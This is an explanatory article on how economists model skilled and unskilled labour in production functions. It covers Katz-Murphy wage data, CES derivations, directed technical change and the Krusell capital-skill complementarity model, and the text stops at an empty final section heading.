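# Skilled and unskilled labour in production functions: skill-biased technical change, capital-skill complementarity and rising wage inequality

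## Rising wage gaps and the model with one kind of labour

A production function is a formula for the output of a firm or a whole economy, given the quantities of inputs such as labour and capital. The simplest versions treat labour as a single input. Economists who study wages usually split labour into skill types, each treated as a separate input. Most often they use two types, "skilled" workers with a college degree and "unskilled" workers with a high school diploma. They classify workers by education because surveys record it, but the labels are crude, since a good electrician has skills that no diploma records.

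Dividing labour into skilled and unskilled allows a model to show how technology changes relative pay. Computers may raise the productivity of educated workers more than that of others, which economists call skill-biased technical change. New equipment may also work well alongside educated workers and replace others, which they call capital-skill complementarity. Economists have used both ideas mainly to explain American wages after about 1980. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) covers both in its review of what economists know about AI and employment.

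### American wages and American graduates, 1963–1987

Much of the later work starts from the wage record in Katz and Murphy's *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992). They used 25 consecutive March rounds of the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey, covering about 1.4 million workers. They sorted the workers into 320 groups by sex, education and years of experience. For each group they computed the average weekly wage of full-time workers, adjusted for inflation, and they combined the groups using the same weights in every year. The fixed weights matter because the workforce was becoming more educated and more female, so a plain average would have mixed changes in pay with changes in who was working.

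The table gives their figures in log points, which are 100 times the change in the natural logarithm. For small changes, a log point is close to one per cent. Subtracting the high school figure from the college figure gives the change in the relative wage.

| | 1963–71 | 1971–79 | 1979–87 | 1963–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weekly wage, 8–11 years of schooling | 17.1 | 0.3 | −6.6 | 10.9 |
| Real weekly wage, high school graduates | 16.7 | 1.4 | −4.0 | 14.1 |
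| Real weekly wage, some college | 16.4 | −3.4 | 1.5 | 14.4 |
| Real weekly wage, college graduates | 25.5 | −10.1 | 7.7 | 23.1 |
| College relative to high school graduates | 8.8 | −11.5 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| College graduates' share of labour supply | 17.8 | 24.1 | 15.6 | 57.5 |

Between 1979 and 1987 the real wage of college graduates rose by 7.7 log points, after falling by 10.1 in the 1970s, while that of high school graduates fell by 4.0. The changes were larger among young workers. Over the same eight years, the real wage of men with a high school diploma and no more than five years of experience fell by 19.8 log points, or about 18 per cent, which left it slightly below its 1963 level. The real wage of young male college graduates rose by 10.8 log points. For young workers of both sexes, the college wage was 1.61 times the high school wage in 1969, 1.44 times in 1979 and 1.82 times in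 1987.

Over the same period, college graduates' share of all hours worked doubled, from 13.0 per cent in 1963 to 26.3 per cent in 1987, while the share of high school dropouts fell from 39.2 to 12.6 per cent. (The last row of the table instead weights each group's hours by its average relative wage.) The relative wage of graduates still ended the period 9 log points higher, although doubling the supply of something normally lowers its price. Acemoglu (2002), in *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market*, found the same pattern over a longer period. College graduates rose from just over 6 per cent of American workers in 1939 to more than 28 per cent in 1996, with no tendency for the return to college to fall.

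The supply of graduates seems to have affected when their relative wage rose and fell. Supply grew fastest in the 1970s, when the relative wage fell, and slowest in the 1980s, when the wage rose. But over the whole period, changes in demand must have raised the relative wage by more than the growth in supply lowered it, and Katz and Murphy's formal tests support this conclusion.

### From a production function to a wage

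Deriving wages from a production function requires an assumption about competition. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with other inputs held fixed. If one more hour of a worker's time adds $30 of output and costs the firm $25, the firm gains by adding the hour. It keeps adding hours, each worth a little less than the last because more people are sharing the same machines, until the next hour would add only what it costs. If every firm does this and workers can move to whichever firm pays more, the wage of each kind of worker equals that worker's marginal product.

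Katz and Murphy base their calculations on this rule. It is especially open to question for the 1980s, when American unions were weakening and inflation was reducing the real value of the minimum wage. Either could have changed what people earned without changing what they produced.

Firms can often produce the same output with a different mix of skilled and unskilled workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they change the mix. It is the percentage fall in the ratio of skilled to unskilled labour that firms use when the relative wage of skilled labour rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is 2, a one per cent rise in graduates' relative wage leads firms to cut the ratio of graduates to other workers by two per cent. If it is zero, production needs the two groups in fixed proportions, so the relative wage does not affect the mix. If it is infinite, the two groups are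 interchangeable, and firms hire only from whichever group costs less for the same work, however small the difference.

Economists measure substitution between machines and people in the same way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of a self-checkout machine, which replaces a cashier, so small improvements in the machine can put many cashiers out of work. In their other example, an autopilot makes the pilot using it more valuable.

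### Why one kind of labour does not fit

Even if there is only one kind of labour, workers can earn different wages because some supply more of it in an hour than others. Economists measure this labour in efficiency units. In *Wage Equations Part 1*, Heckman (2016) writes a worker's wage as the price of a unit times the number of units the worker has. Under competition, that price is the same for everybody.

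The Cobb-Douglas function, the usual textbook production function, shows what follows. Let Y be output, A the level of technology, K capital, N the hours of high school graduates and G the hours of college graduates. A high school graduate supplies one unit of labour per hour and a college graduate supplies g units. The number α, between 0 and 1, is fixed. Then:

Y = A Kᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ, where L = N + gG

high school wage = (1−α) A (K/L)ᵅ and college wage = g × (1−α) A (K/L)ᵅ

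The college wage divided by the high school wage equals g, because technology, capital and the numbers of workers of each type cancel.

If α is one third and g is 1.5, an eightfold increase in capital with labour unchanged doubles both wages, and the college wage is still 1.5 times the high school wage. Doubling A has the same effect. If the supply of graduate labour doubles from 20 hours to 40, alongside 70 hours of high school labour, total labour rises from 100 units to 130. Each unit then has less capital to work with, so both wages fall by about 8 per cent and their ratio remains 1.5. In this model, an increase in the supply of graduates or a rise in productivity due to computers changes both wages in the same proportion.

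A more flexible formula does not solve this problem. Cobb-Douglas also fixes labour's share of national income at 1−α, which conflicts with the fall in labour's share in the advanced economies since the 1980s. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recount, economists moved to the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which capital's share can rise at the expense of labour's. But as long as labour enters as a single total, a graduate's marginal product is g times a high school graduate's under any formula, so capital and technology can change both workers' wages but not the ratio between them.

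This model fits the table only if g rose by 8.8 log points in the years to 1971, fell by 11.5 over the next eight years, and rose by 11.7 over the eight after that. It could have changed because universities or high schools became better or worse at teaching. College expansion also changes who is in each group, since the additional students tend to be weaker than earlier graduates and stronger than people who still do not go.

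When more people go to college, the average ability of both graduates and non-graduates changes, and the effect on the gap between them is hard to predict. Acemoglu considers a case in which ability is spread evenly over a range and everyone above some cutoff goes to college. Graduates' average ability then exceeds non-graduates' by half the width of the range, wherever the cutoff lies. Expanding college lowers both averages by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. Other distributions of ability give different results, so the effect has to be estimated from data.

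To test whether the college premium rose because the workers themselves had changed, Acemoglu follows men who had finished their schooling long before the 1980s. Among white American-born men born between 1936 and 1940, college graduates in 1980 earned 1.54 times as much as men with twelve years of schooling. By 1990 the ratio was 1.80. Changes to schools or admissions in the 1980s could not have affected which of these men had gone to college. The gap tends to widen with age, but for men born ten years earlier, who passed through the same ages in the 1970s, the ratio fell from 1.61 to 1.57. Acemoglu concludes that the premium rose mainly because the market paid more for skill, and that changes in the workers played a smaller part.

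The best reply is *Human Capital Prices, Productivity, and Growth* (Bowlus and Robinson, 2012), which estimates separate series for the price and the quantity of human capital at four levels of education. The four prices moved closely together, and the college premium rose more because of changes in relative quantities than changes in relative prices. If Bowlus and Robinson are right, a good part of what looks like growing demand for graduates is an increase in the human capital each graduate supplies. Their result also points to a weakness in the cohort comparison, which depends on ten years of ageing adding the same amount of skill in every decade. That assumption would fail if workers train more when skill pays better.

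In the strict one-labour model, relative prices cannot change at all, so changes in workers' skills must explain the whole change in relative wages. It seems unlikely that the skills of middle-aged men changed course from one decade to the next by enough to do that.

The West Bank and Gaza had no institutions of higher education before 1972. As colleges opened, the number of Palestinian graduates grew very quickly. In a 1995 study that Acemoglu summarises, the economist Joshua Angrist found that the college premium soon fell from as much as 40 per cent to below 20 per cent. Lower-quality degrees from the new colleges could explain some of the fall. The more natural reading is that graduates and other workers do different jobs, and that employers pay less for one kind of work when many more people offer it.

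Most economists took that step. For example, Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *Explaining Rising Wage Inequality*, treat different levels of schooling as different skills rather than as larger and smaller amounts of the same skill. The version with two skill groups that are imperfect substitutes for each other has lasted well. Autor (2026), in his graduate lecture slides *Skills, tasks, technologies*, still describes it as "a theoretical and empirical success".

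### Three meanings of inequality

Arguments about wages often run together three things that behaved differently.

Inequality between education groups is the gap in average pay between groups such as college and high school graduates. The usual measure is the college premium, or skill premium, which is the college wage divided by the high school wage, normally in logs. The relative-wage row in the table shows changes in this premium. A production function with two skill types is mainly a theory of what determines it.

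Inequality within groups is the spread of wages among people of the same sex, education and experience. It is large because those three traits account for only about a third of the differences in wages across workers. Katz and Murphy measure it by predicting each worker's wage from the three traits and looking at how widely actual wages scatter around the prediction. Within-group inequality was already growing in the 1970s, while the college premium was falling, and Acemoglu argues that no model with a single index of skill can account for both trends. Figures for overall inequality include gaps both within and between groups. By one such measure, reported by Acemoglu, an American worker at the 90th percentile of the wage distribution earned 266 per cent more than one at the 10th in 1971, and 366 per cent more in 1995.

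Comparisons between and within industries can concern either pay or the demand for skill, and the two are easily confused. On pay, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that wage gaps widened both between industries and between jobs in the same industry. Demand for skill can also shift between or within industries. If steelworks close and hospitals expand, the demand for graduates rises even though no employer has changed its mix of staff, because hospitals employ a larger share of graduates. Economists call this a between-industry demand shift. If the steelworks stay open and replace labourers with engineers, the shift is within the industry.

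Separating shifts of work between industries from changes in staffing within them helps in tracing causes. Changes in what people buy and most effects of foreign trade move work from one industry to another, while a technology that favours educated workers should change staffing even in industries that are neither growing nor shrinking. But trade can also change staffing within an industry. A firm that sends its assembly work abroad and keeps its designers at home ends up with a more educated workforce without adopting any new technology.

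## How a production function with two skill types sets relative wages

Katz and Murphy could distinguish 320 groups of workers in their data, but they worked with two because a production function with 320 groups has too many unknowns. An employer can easily replace a 25-year-old high school graduate with a 30-year-old one, but can hardly replace either with a 50-year-old engineer. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one group can replace another, and it may differ for every pair of groups. With 320 groups there are 320 × 319 / 2 = 51,040 pairs, and so up to 51,040 elasticities to estimate. The surveys provide only 8,000 wages, 25 yearly observations for each group.

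### From 320 groups to two

*Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (Katz and Autor, 1998) reviews ways around this problem. John Bound and George Johnson kept 32 groups and assumed the same elasticity for every pair. This leaves only one elasticity to estimate, but it treats a young male high school dropout as equally substitutable for a young man with a diploma and an experienced woman with a degree. Kevin Murphy and Finis Welch instead treated each worker as a bundle of a few underlying skills. Most studies of the college premium merge the groups into two types, which makes the model easier to estimate and interpret but loses most of the detail.

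Merging workers into two types assumes that workers of the same type are perfect substitutes, though not necessarily equally productive. If experienced high school graduates earn 1.5 times as much as beginners on average, an hour of their work counts as 1.5 beginner hours. The ratio then stays at 1.5 however many of each there are, as in the model with one kind of labour. This assumption does not hold exactly. Between 1979 and 1987, the real wage of men with a high school diploma and 26 to 35 years of experience fell by only 2.8 log points, far less than that of beginners.

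Many workers belong clearly to neither type. Katz and Murphy treated people with exactly twelve years of schooling as pure high school labour and people with a degree as pure college labour. They regressed the wages of everyone else on those two wages over time. On that basis, a worker with some college counts as 0.69 of a high school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate. A dropout counts as 0.93 of a high school graduate and −0.05 of a college graduate, a negative number produced by the regression. Adding up workers with these weights gives two totals, which economists call college equivalents and high school equivalents. Other researchers assign half of the workers with some college to each total, and Katz and Autor report that this gives much the same results.

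Sorting people by education also lets economists treat the supply of graduates as given and ask what wage it leads to. Most people finish school years before they earn the wage in question, so this year's wages have little effect on this year's supply of graduates. Sorting by occupation makes this harder because workers can change jobs when pay changes.

### Deriving the relative wage

Let H be the hours of college equivalents and L the hours of high school equivalents (L no longer stands for all labour). A_H is the amount of effective work in an hour of skilled labour and A_L the amount in an hour of unskilled labour, so better technology for graduates appears as a rise in A_H. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of production depends on skilled work. With σ as the elasticity of substitution, the CES function is:

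Y = [λ(A_H H)^r + (1−λ)(A_L L)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

This production function omits capital. The omission does not affect relative wages if more capital raises the marginal products of both types of labour in the same proportion, because capital then cancels from their ratio. McAdam and Willman (2015), in *Unraveling the skill premium*, point out that studies of this kind make this assumption without testing it. It would be false if equipment raised the marginal product of graduates proportionally more than that of other workers.

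Each wage is again a marginal product, so differentiating output with respect to H and then L, and using the fact that 1−r equals 1/σ, gives:

w_H = λ × A_H^r × H^(−1/σ) × Y^(1/σ)

w_L = (1−λ) × A_L^r × L^(−1/σ) × Y^(1/σ)

Dividing the skilled wage by the unskilled wage removes output, which appears in both:

w_H/w_L = [λ/(1−λ)] × (A_H/A_L)^r × (H/L)^(−1/σ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

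**ln(w_H/w_L) = constant + ((σ−1)/σ) ln(A_H/A_L) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)**

The constant is ln(λ/(1−λ)). The last term is the effect of supply. If skilled hours rise by one per cent relative to unskilled hours, the college premium falls by 1/σ per cent, other things equal. The middle term is the effect of technology, and the sign of its coefficient depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had described the same contest in the 1970s. He suggested that technology tends to raise the demand for educated workers, and wrote of a "race between technological development and access to education", a phrase Katz and Autor quote. In the equation, the premium rises when the technology term raises it by more than the supply term lowers it, and falls when the supply term has the larger effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, call this approach a mainstay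 of labour economics, and credit its standard formal version to Katz and Murphy and to a 2008 book by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz.

The σ in this equation reflects substitution across the whole economy as well as within firms. If graduates become cheaper, a bank may hire more of them, consumers may buy more of the things graduates make, and companies may change what they export. Katz and Autor stress that the national elasticity includes all these responses. A country could therefore have a high elasticity even if every factory in it used skilled and unskilled workers in fixed proportions.

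### Why the elasticity has to exceed one

In this model, making graduates more productive raises their relative pay only if σ is greater than 1.

Suppose new software makes an hour of graduate work yield ten per cent more. Each graduate now supplies more effective work, which raises the graduate wage. But the economy also has more effective graduate work in total, which lowers the price of each unit. That price falls by about 10/σ per cent relative to the price of unskilled work, so the relative wage of graduates changes by about 10 − 10/σ per cent. The table shows this change for several values of σ, alongside the effect of an equal rise in the number of graduates. Changes are in log points.

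| σ | Premium after a rise of 10 in A_H/A_L | Premium after a rise of 10 in H/L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10.0 | −20.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −10.0 |
| 1.41 | +2.9 | −7.1 |
| 4 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Infinite | +10.0 | 0 |

An infinite elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour gives the model with a single kind of labour. The relative supply of skilled workers then has no effect on the skill premium, which moves one for one with their relative productivity.

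When the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour is below 1, technology that makes skilled workers more productive lowers their relative wage. Suppose each operation in a hospital needs one hour of a surgeon's time and three hours of nursing, and neither can replace the other. If a new instrument lets surgeons work twice as fast, the hospital has more surgeon time than its nurses can support. It then competes for nurses and has surgeons to spare, so nurses' pay rises relative to surgeons' pay.

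At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, and the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The wage bill of skilled workers divided by that of unskilled workers then equals λ/(1−λ), regardless of changes in productivity or supply. McAdam and Willman take US data as evidence against this case, because the relative wage and relative supply of skilled workers have both trended upwards, raising their relative wage bill. This argument works only if λ is constant, since a steady rise in λ would produce the same trend even with σ = 1.

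A rise in A_H/A_L means that skilled workers get better at the jobs they already do. A rise in λ means that work passes from unskilled to skilled workers, as when a factory replaces machine minders with technicians who program the machines. Katz and Autor, following George Johnson and Frank Stafford, call the first intensive and the second extensive skill-biased technical change. A rise in λ increases the premium at any finite elasticity, whereas a rise in A_H/A_L does so only if σ exceeds 1. Most studies keep λ constant and attribute the whole shift to A_H/A_L, partly because data on wages and hours cannot separate the two.

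### An example with invented growth rates

Katz and Murphy estimated σ at 1.41. At that value, the coefficient on technology is 0.41/1.41, or about 0.29, and the coefficient on supply is 1/1.41, or about 0.71. Suppose relative productivity A_H/A_L grows by 8 log points a year for thirty years, while the growth of relative supply changes from decade to decade. All figures are log points per year.

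| Decade | Growth of H/L | Technology term | Supply term | Change in premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | +2.3 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Second | 5 | +2.3 | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| Third | 2 | +2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

The premium barely moves in the first decade, falls by 12 log points in the second and rises by 9 in the third, even though the pace of technological change stays constant. A rapid rise in the number of graduates followed by slower growth is enough to produce this pattern, which resembles what happened in the United States after 1970.

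In this example, σ is 1.41, so relative productivity must grow about 2.4 times as fast as relative supply to hold the premium steady. At the assumed growth of 8 log points a year, the productivity of a graduate hour relative to other work more than doubles every ten years and is eleven times as high after thirty. Graduates are unlikely to have improved that much at unchanged jobs, so A_H/A_L probably also reflects other changes, including the movement of work from one skill type to the other.

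### The technology term is a residual

Nobody observes A_H/A_L. Surveys record wages and hours, and economists work backwards from those to the technology that would reconcile them. Katz and Murphy write the demand shift as a single series D, which for any assumed σ is:

D = σ ln(w_H/w_L) + ln(H/L)

Here, D equals (σ−1) ln(A_H/A_L) plus σ times the constant. D rises by construction if graduates become more numerous and their relative wage does not fall.

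The estimated growth of D also depends heavily on σ. In the invented example, the true σ is 1.41 and D grows by a steady 3.3 log points a year. An economist who saw the same wages and supplies but believed that σ was 4 would calculate that D grew by 3.8 log points a year in the first decade, by almost nothing in the second and by 5.6 a year in the third. The economist would conclude that demand for graduates had stalled and then surged, and might look for an invention to explain the surge.

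Katz and Murphy found the same ambiguity in the real data. Their series for 1963 to 1987 shows fairly steady growth in demand if the elasticity is between 0.5 and 1, but a marked slowdown in the 1970s and faster growth in the 1980s if it is moderate or high. Each version fits the wages and quantities exactly. Whether demand accelerated in the computer age therefore depends on the elasticity, which has to be estimated from the same data. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020), which estimates elasticities from industry data in several countries, calls estimating them from national time series notoriously difficult.

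Even a well-measured D would not be a measure of technology. Katz and Autor list what else can move it:

- cheaper computers or other equipment that affect the two types differently
- work that firms send abroad
- changes in what consumers buy, and foreign competition that shifts production between industries

Unions can also make the formula give the wrong answer. Suppose a union holds unskilled wages above the competitive level and persuades the firm to keep more unskilled workers than it would choose at that wage. If the union then collapses, the relative pay and relative employment of skilled workers can both rise, and an economist using the formula would infer a demand shift that never happened. If the firm had instead been free to choose how many unskilled workers to employ at the union wage, the formula would still give the right answer, because the firm would have been on its demand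 curve throughout.

Given σ, the two-type model gives the size of the demand shift needed to explain wages and supplies. Identifying the cause of that shift requires other evidence.

### Why inventions might follow the supply of graduates

In the United States, the relative supply of college equivalents grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 1940 to 1970 and by 5.2 per cent a year in the 1970s, and the demand for graduates then accelerated. The equation takes technology as given, so this timing looks like a coincidence. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, argues that the extra graduates may have caused the extra demand, because new technologies are "not complementary to skills by nature, but by design". Both a fast food cashier and an accountant can use a computer, for example, and what it does for each depends on what its developers found worthwhile to build.

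A machine or program is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so the profit from inventing one depends on how many people will use it. When there are more graduates, tools for graduates have a larger market, and firms put more research into developing them. But a larger supply of graduates also makes the goods they produce cheaper, which reduces what a tool for making those goods can earn. In Acemoglu's model, the market-size effect outweighs the price effect when σ is above 1. Economists call this theory directed technical change.

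The model has two sectors, one employing skilled and the other unskilled workers, each with its own machines. An inventor who improves a machine holds a patent and earns monopoly profits until somebody improves it again. Firms in each sector divide their revenue between machines and wages in fixed proportions, so the wage bill of skilled workers, w_H H, measures the market for their machines. Better machines also cost more to improve. In the long run, research in the two sectors must be equally profitable, which requires the wage bill divided by the level of technology to move in step in both. In logarithms:

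ln(A_H/A_L) = constant + ln(w_H/w_L) + ln(H/L)

Putting this into the wage equation and collecting terms gives the long-run relation between the premium and supply:

**ln(w_H/w_L) = constant + (σ−2) ln(H/L)**

In the short run, before technology responds, a one per cent rise in the relative supply of skilled workers lowers the skill premium by 1/σ per cent. The premium then recovers as inventors develop more technologies for skilled workers to use. If σ is between 1 and 2, it recovers only part of the loss. If σ is above 2, it ends higher than it began, so the long-run demand curve for skilled workers slopes upwards. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* generalises the result to other inputs, again provided that the elasticity is large enough.

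The threshold of 2 is a serious obstacle for the stronger version of the theory. At σ = 1.41, a rise of 40 log points in relative supply, roughly what happened between 1971 and 1979, lowers the premium by 28 log points at first and by 24 in the long run, so inventors would undo only a small part of the fall. In Acemoglu's illustration, the same increase in supply leaves the premium about 2.5 per cent above its starting point, close to the actual change between 1971 and 1987. But the parameters he chose imply an elasticity of about 2.05. At 1.8 the premium would end 8 log points below its starting point, and at 2.4 it would end 16 above. He calls the exercise purely illustrative and warns that small changes in the parameters matter a great deal.

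He reconciles it with the lower published estimates by matching them to a narrower elasticity, which holds constant both the machines firms use and the designs on the market. In his illustration that elasticity is about 1.36. This reading is possible, but 25 years of national data cover ample time for firms to buy more of the machines already for sale. The broader elasticity therefore seems the better match, and most estimates of it would then be below 2. *Aggregate elasticity of substitution between skills* points out that the effect of education subsidies on inequality also depends on this parameter. Above the threshold, a policy meant to narrow the gap by sending more people to college would eventually widen it.

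The weaker claim, that inventors respond to the supply of skill without fully reversing its effect, requires no such elasticity, but it does require that the supply grew first. Acemoglu argues that much of the growth did come first, because large, well-educated cohorts born after the Second World War were replacing people who had rarely gone to college. Only 7.5 per cent of Americans aged 55 or over in 1970 had a degree, against 21.3 per cent of those aged 30 to 34 in 1981. Draft deferments for students during the Vietnam War and a large expansion of federal aid also raised enrolment. Few of these students can have gone to college because they foresaw the high college wage premium of the 1980s.

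Earlier history offers some support for the theory. American high schools expanded rapidly in the 1910s, and the pay of white-collar workers fell sharply relative to that of blue-collar workers. In the 1920s the supply of high school graduates grew even faster, yet the pay gap stopped falling and began to widen slightly. In England, the spinning jenny and other inventions that replaced skilled craftsmen appeared while unskilled migrants from villages and from Ireland were filling the cities. These few episodes cannot rule out that the inventions arose for other reasons. In farming, by contrast, scarcity seems to have influenced invention more than the size of the market did. Land was scarcer in Japan than in the United States, and Japanese farmers were faster to adopt fertilisers, which raised the yield of each acre.

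The mechanism also depends on inventors being able to sell to the whole market. If imitators take all sales beyond some fixed number, additional graduates don't raise the inventor's profit, and only the price effect remains. Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to trade with poorer countries. If American firms can sell their technology there, the market for tools used by unskilled workers grows, and wage inequality in the United States falls or rises only a little. If those countries copy the technology without paying, trade still raises the relative price of goods made by skilled workers, which gives inventors more reason to improve the machines skilled workers use. Estimates that take technology as given would then understate the effect of trade on wages.

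## How cheaper equipment can raise the demand for skill

In 1969 Zvi Griliches proposed that capital replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, a hypothesis known as capital-skill complementarity. If so, as an economy accumulates machines, demand for skilled workers will rise relative to demand for unskilled ones, even if no invention changes what either group can do. McAdam and Willman report that Griliches found this pattern in data on American manufacturing.

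Complementarity between capital and skill could explain an older version of the puzzle about graduates. Griliches (1970), in *Notes on the Role of Education in Production Functions and Growth Accounting*, calculated that the share of men in the American labour force who had finished high school rose from 28 per cent in 1940 to 58 per cent in 1967. Yet the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers seemed to have stayed roughly constant for two decades. Demand for skilled workers must have grown about as fast as supply, possibly because physical capital had accumulated.

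Griliches was less sure that complementarity explained the rise in the college premium after 1980. In *Education, Human Capital, and Growth* (1996), he called the evidence "rather weak", citing his own work with Eli Berman and John Bound.

Earlier studies had attributed most of the rise in the premium to an unobservable technology trend. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, returned to the hypothesis to see how much of the rise they could explain with measured quantities, namely the hours of two types of worker and the stocks of two types of capital.

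The two types of capital are equipment, such as machines, computers and software, and structures, such as offices and factories. *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021) extended the data to 2019. The quality-adjusted price of equipment, relative to consumer prices, fell by 4.3 per cent a year from 1963 to 1992 and by 6.6 per cent a year after that. By 2019 the United States had more than eighty times as much equipment as in 1963 but only about 4.7 times as many structures, a difference that a single total for capital would hide.

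### A production function with four inputs

As before, H and L are the hours of skilled and unskilled workers, and A_H and A_L are the amounts of effective work in an hour of each. Let E be the stock of equipment, B the stock of structures ("buildings") and A the general level of technology. The Krusell function combines the inputs in three steps:

X = [κE^ρ + (1−κ)(A_H H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Q = [μ(A_L L)^θ + (1−μ)X^θ]^(1/θ)

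Y = A B^α Q^(1−α)

The first line combines equipment and skilled labour into a composite, X, which one can think of as skilled work done with machines. The second line combines X with unskilled labour, and the third adds structures in Cobb-Douglas form. The weights κ and μ lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of structures.

The exponents ρ and θ determine how easily firms can substitute one input for another, as r did in the function with two inputs. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour is 1/(1−ρ), and the elasticity between unskilled labour and the composite is 1/(1−θ). Krusell and colleagues estimated ρ at −0.495, θ at 0.401 and α at 0.117 from American data for 1963 to 1992. The elasticities are therefore 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour and 1.67 between unskilled labour and the composite.

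A single CES formula has only one elasticity, so a model with several elasticities has to combine the inputs in stages. McAdam and Willman stress that the modeller must choose the order in advance. If the model combined skilled and unskilled labour first and added equipment afterwards, equipment would have to substitute equally well for both. Equipment would then cancel out of the relative wage, making capital-skill complementarity impossible. According to Ohanian and colleagues, the original paper rejected that restriction as inconsistent with the data.

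The order in which Krusell and colleagues combined the inputs also requires unskilled labour to be exactly as easy to replace with equipment as with skilled labour, so a checkout machine and an engineer are equally good substitutes for a cashier. The choice of order is still disputed. McAdam and Willman estimated several versions and found that the best-fitting one combined the two kinds of labour first and let skilled workers' productivity grow faster.

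### From a cheaper machine to a higher premium

An engineering firm might employ engineers who use computers and machinists who don't. It buys computers until another one would only just earn back its cost, so when the price of computing halves, it buys more. Each engineer then has more computing power, and because computers are poor substitutes for engineers, an extra hour of engineering becomes more valuable. Machinists gain less, since the engineers and their computers can take over some of their work. Other firms face the same prices and also want more engineers. The number of engineers can grow only slowly, so firms bid up engineers' pay relative to machinists'.

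In the encyclopedia entry *Skill-Biased Technical Change*, Violante, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, puts the fall in the price of information technologies at 10 per cent a year. Information equipment and software rose from 6 per cent of American private business investment in 1960 to 40 per cent in 2000.

The algebra shows when this mechanism raises the premium. Let s be equipment's share of the composite, meaning payments to equipment as a fraction of all payments to equipment and skilled labour. One per cent more equipment raises the composite by s per cent, with two opposing effects on the relative wage of skilled workers:

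- Skilled hours become scarcer relative to the composite they help to produce, which raises their relative wage by (1−ρ)s per cent.
- The composite becomes more plentiful relative to unskilled labour, so each unit of it is worth less, which lowers the relative wage by (1−θ)s per cent.

The net effect is (θ−ρ)s per cent, which is positive whenever θ exceeds ρ. With the published exponents and a share of 0.3, the gain is 0.45 per cent, the loss is 0.18 per cent and the premium rises by 0.27 per cent.

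Complementarity in this sense depends on how easily equipment substitutes for skilled workers compared with unskilled workers. If θ were 0.6 and ρ were 0.2, equipment would substitute fairly easily for both groups, with elasticities of 2.5 for unskilled workers and 1.25 for skilled workers, but more equipment would still raise the skill premium. Violante's slides *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (2022), which share the original paper's title, give two formal definitions. The first is that more equipment raises the wage of skilled workers proportionally more than that of unskilled workers, and the second is that cheaper equipment raises the relative demand for skilled workers at given wages. In this production function, both hold exactly when θ exceeds ρ.

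Economic theory does not require θ to exceed ρ. Violante notes that machines tended to replace skilled workers in nineteenth-century manufacturing, and that complementarity emerged only in the 1920s and 1930s, as factories moved from assembly lines towards continuous and batch production. Complementarity also varies across the modern economy. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the Krusell model separately for 53 American industries and found complementarity in 44.

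### Three parts of the change in the premium

Differentiating output with respect to H and L, and dividing one marginal product by the other, gives the premium:

w_H/w_L = constant × [κ(E/(A_H H))^ρ + 1−κ]^((θ−ρ)/ρ) × (A_H/A_L)^θ × (H/L)^(−(1−θ))

Structures and general technology cancel, because they raise both wages in the same proportion. Equipment does not cancel unless θ equals ρ. Taking logarithms and writing g( ) for a growth rate gives:

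**g(w_H/w_L) = −(1−θ)[g(H) − g(L)] + θ[g(A_H) − g(A_L)] + (θ−ρ)s[g(E) − g(H) − g(A_H)]**

The first term, the relative quantity effect, corresponds to the supply term in the model without equipment. It lowers the premium when skilled hours grow faster than unskilled hours. The second term, the relative efficiency effect, corresponds to the technology term in that model. It raises the premium when skilled workers' efficiency grows faster than unskilled workers' and θ is positive, which means that the elasticity of substitution between unskilled labour and the composite exceeds 1. The last term, the complementarity effect, depends on how fast equipment grows relative to effective skilled labour.

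Two hypothetical examples show how the quantity and complementarity effects can offset each other. Both use the published exponents and a share of 0.3, and hold unskilled hours and the efficiency of all workers constant. All figures are in per cent a year.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of equipment | 7 | 10 |
| Growth of skilled hours | 4 | 2 |
| Relative quantity effect | −2.4 | −1.2 |
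| Complementarity effect | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Change in the premium | −1.6 | +1.0 |

In the first case, the premium falls even though equipment grows rapidly. Additional graduates lower it by making skilled hours more plentiful and by leaving less equipment for each of those hours. With these numbers, equipment has to grow about 3.2 times as fast as skilled hours to keep the premium steady, which means about 13 per cent a year in the first case and 6.5 per cent in the second.

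The complementarity effect also weakens as equipment accumulates, if ρ is negative. Firms then cannot easily substitute machines for skilled people, so as machines become more abundant, their share, s, of what the two produce together falls. If equipment per skilled hour doubles, s falls from 0.30 to about 0.23, and a further 10 per cent rise in that ratio raises the premium by about 2.1 per cent instead of 2.7 per cent. Equipment therefore has to grow ever faster relative to skilled hours to raise the premium at the same pace.

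The size of the effect also depends on how statisticians measure equipment. A new computer may cost the same as an old one and do ten times as much, so the measured growth of the stock depends on how they adjust prices for quality. Krusell and colleagues argue that official American figures adjust too little, and Ohanian and colleagues therefore use a separate price series. In their data, equipment grew eightyfold between 1963 and 2019, or about 7.8 log points a year. In McAdam and Willman's data, it grew by about 4.5 log points a year between 1963 and 2008. The periods differ, but a gap of that size would change the complementarity effect in the example by about 0.9 per cent a year, nearly as much as the whole rise in the second case.

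### What happens to the unskilled wage

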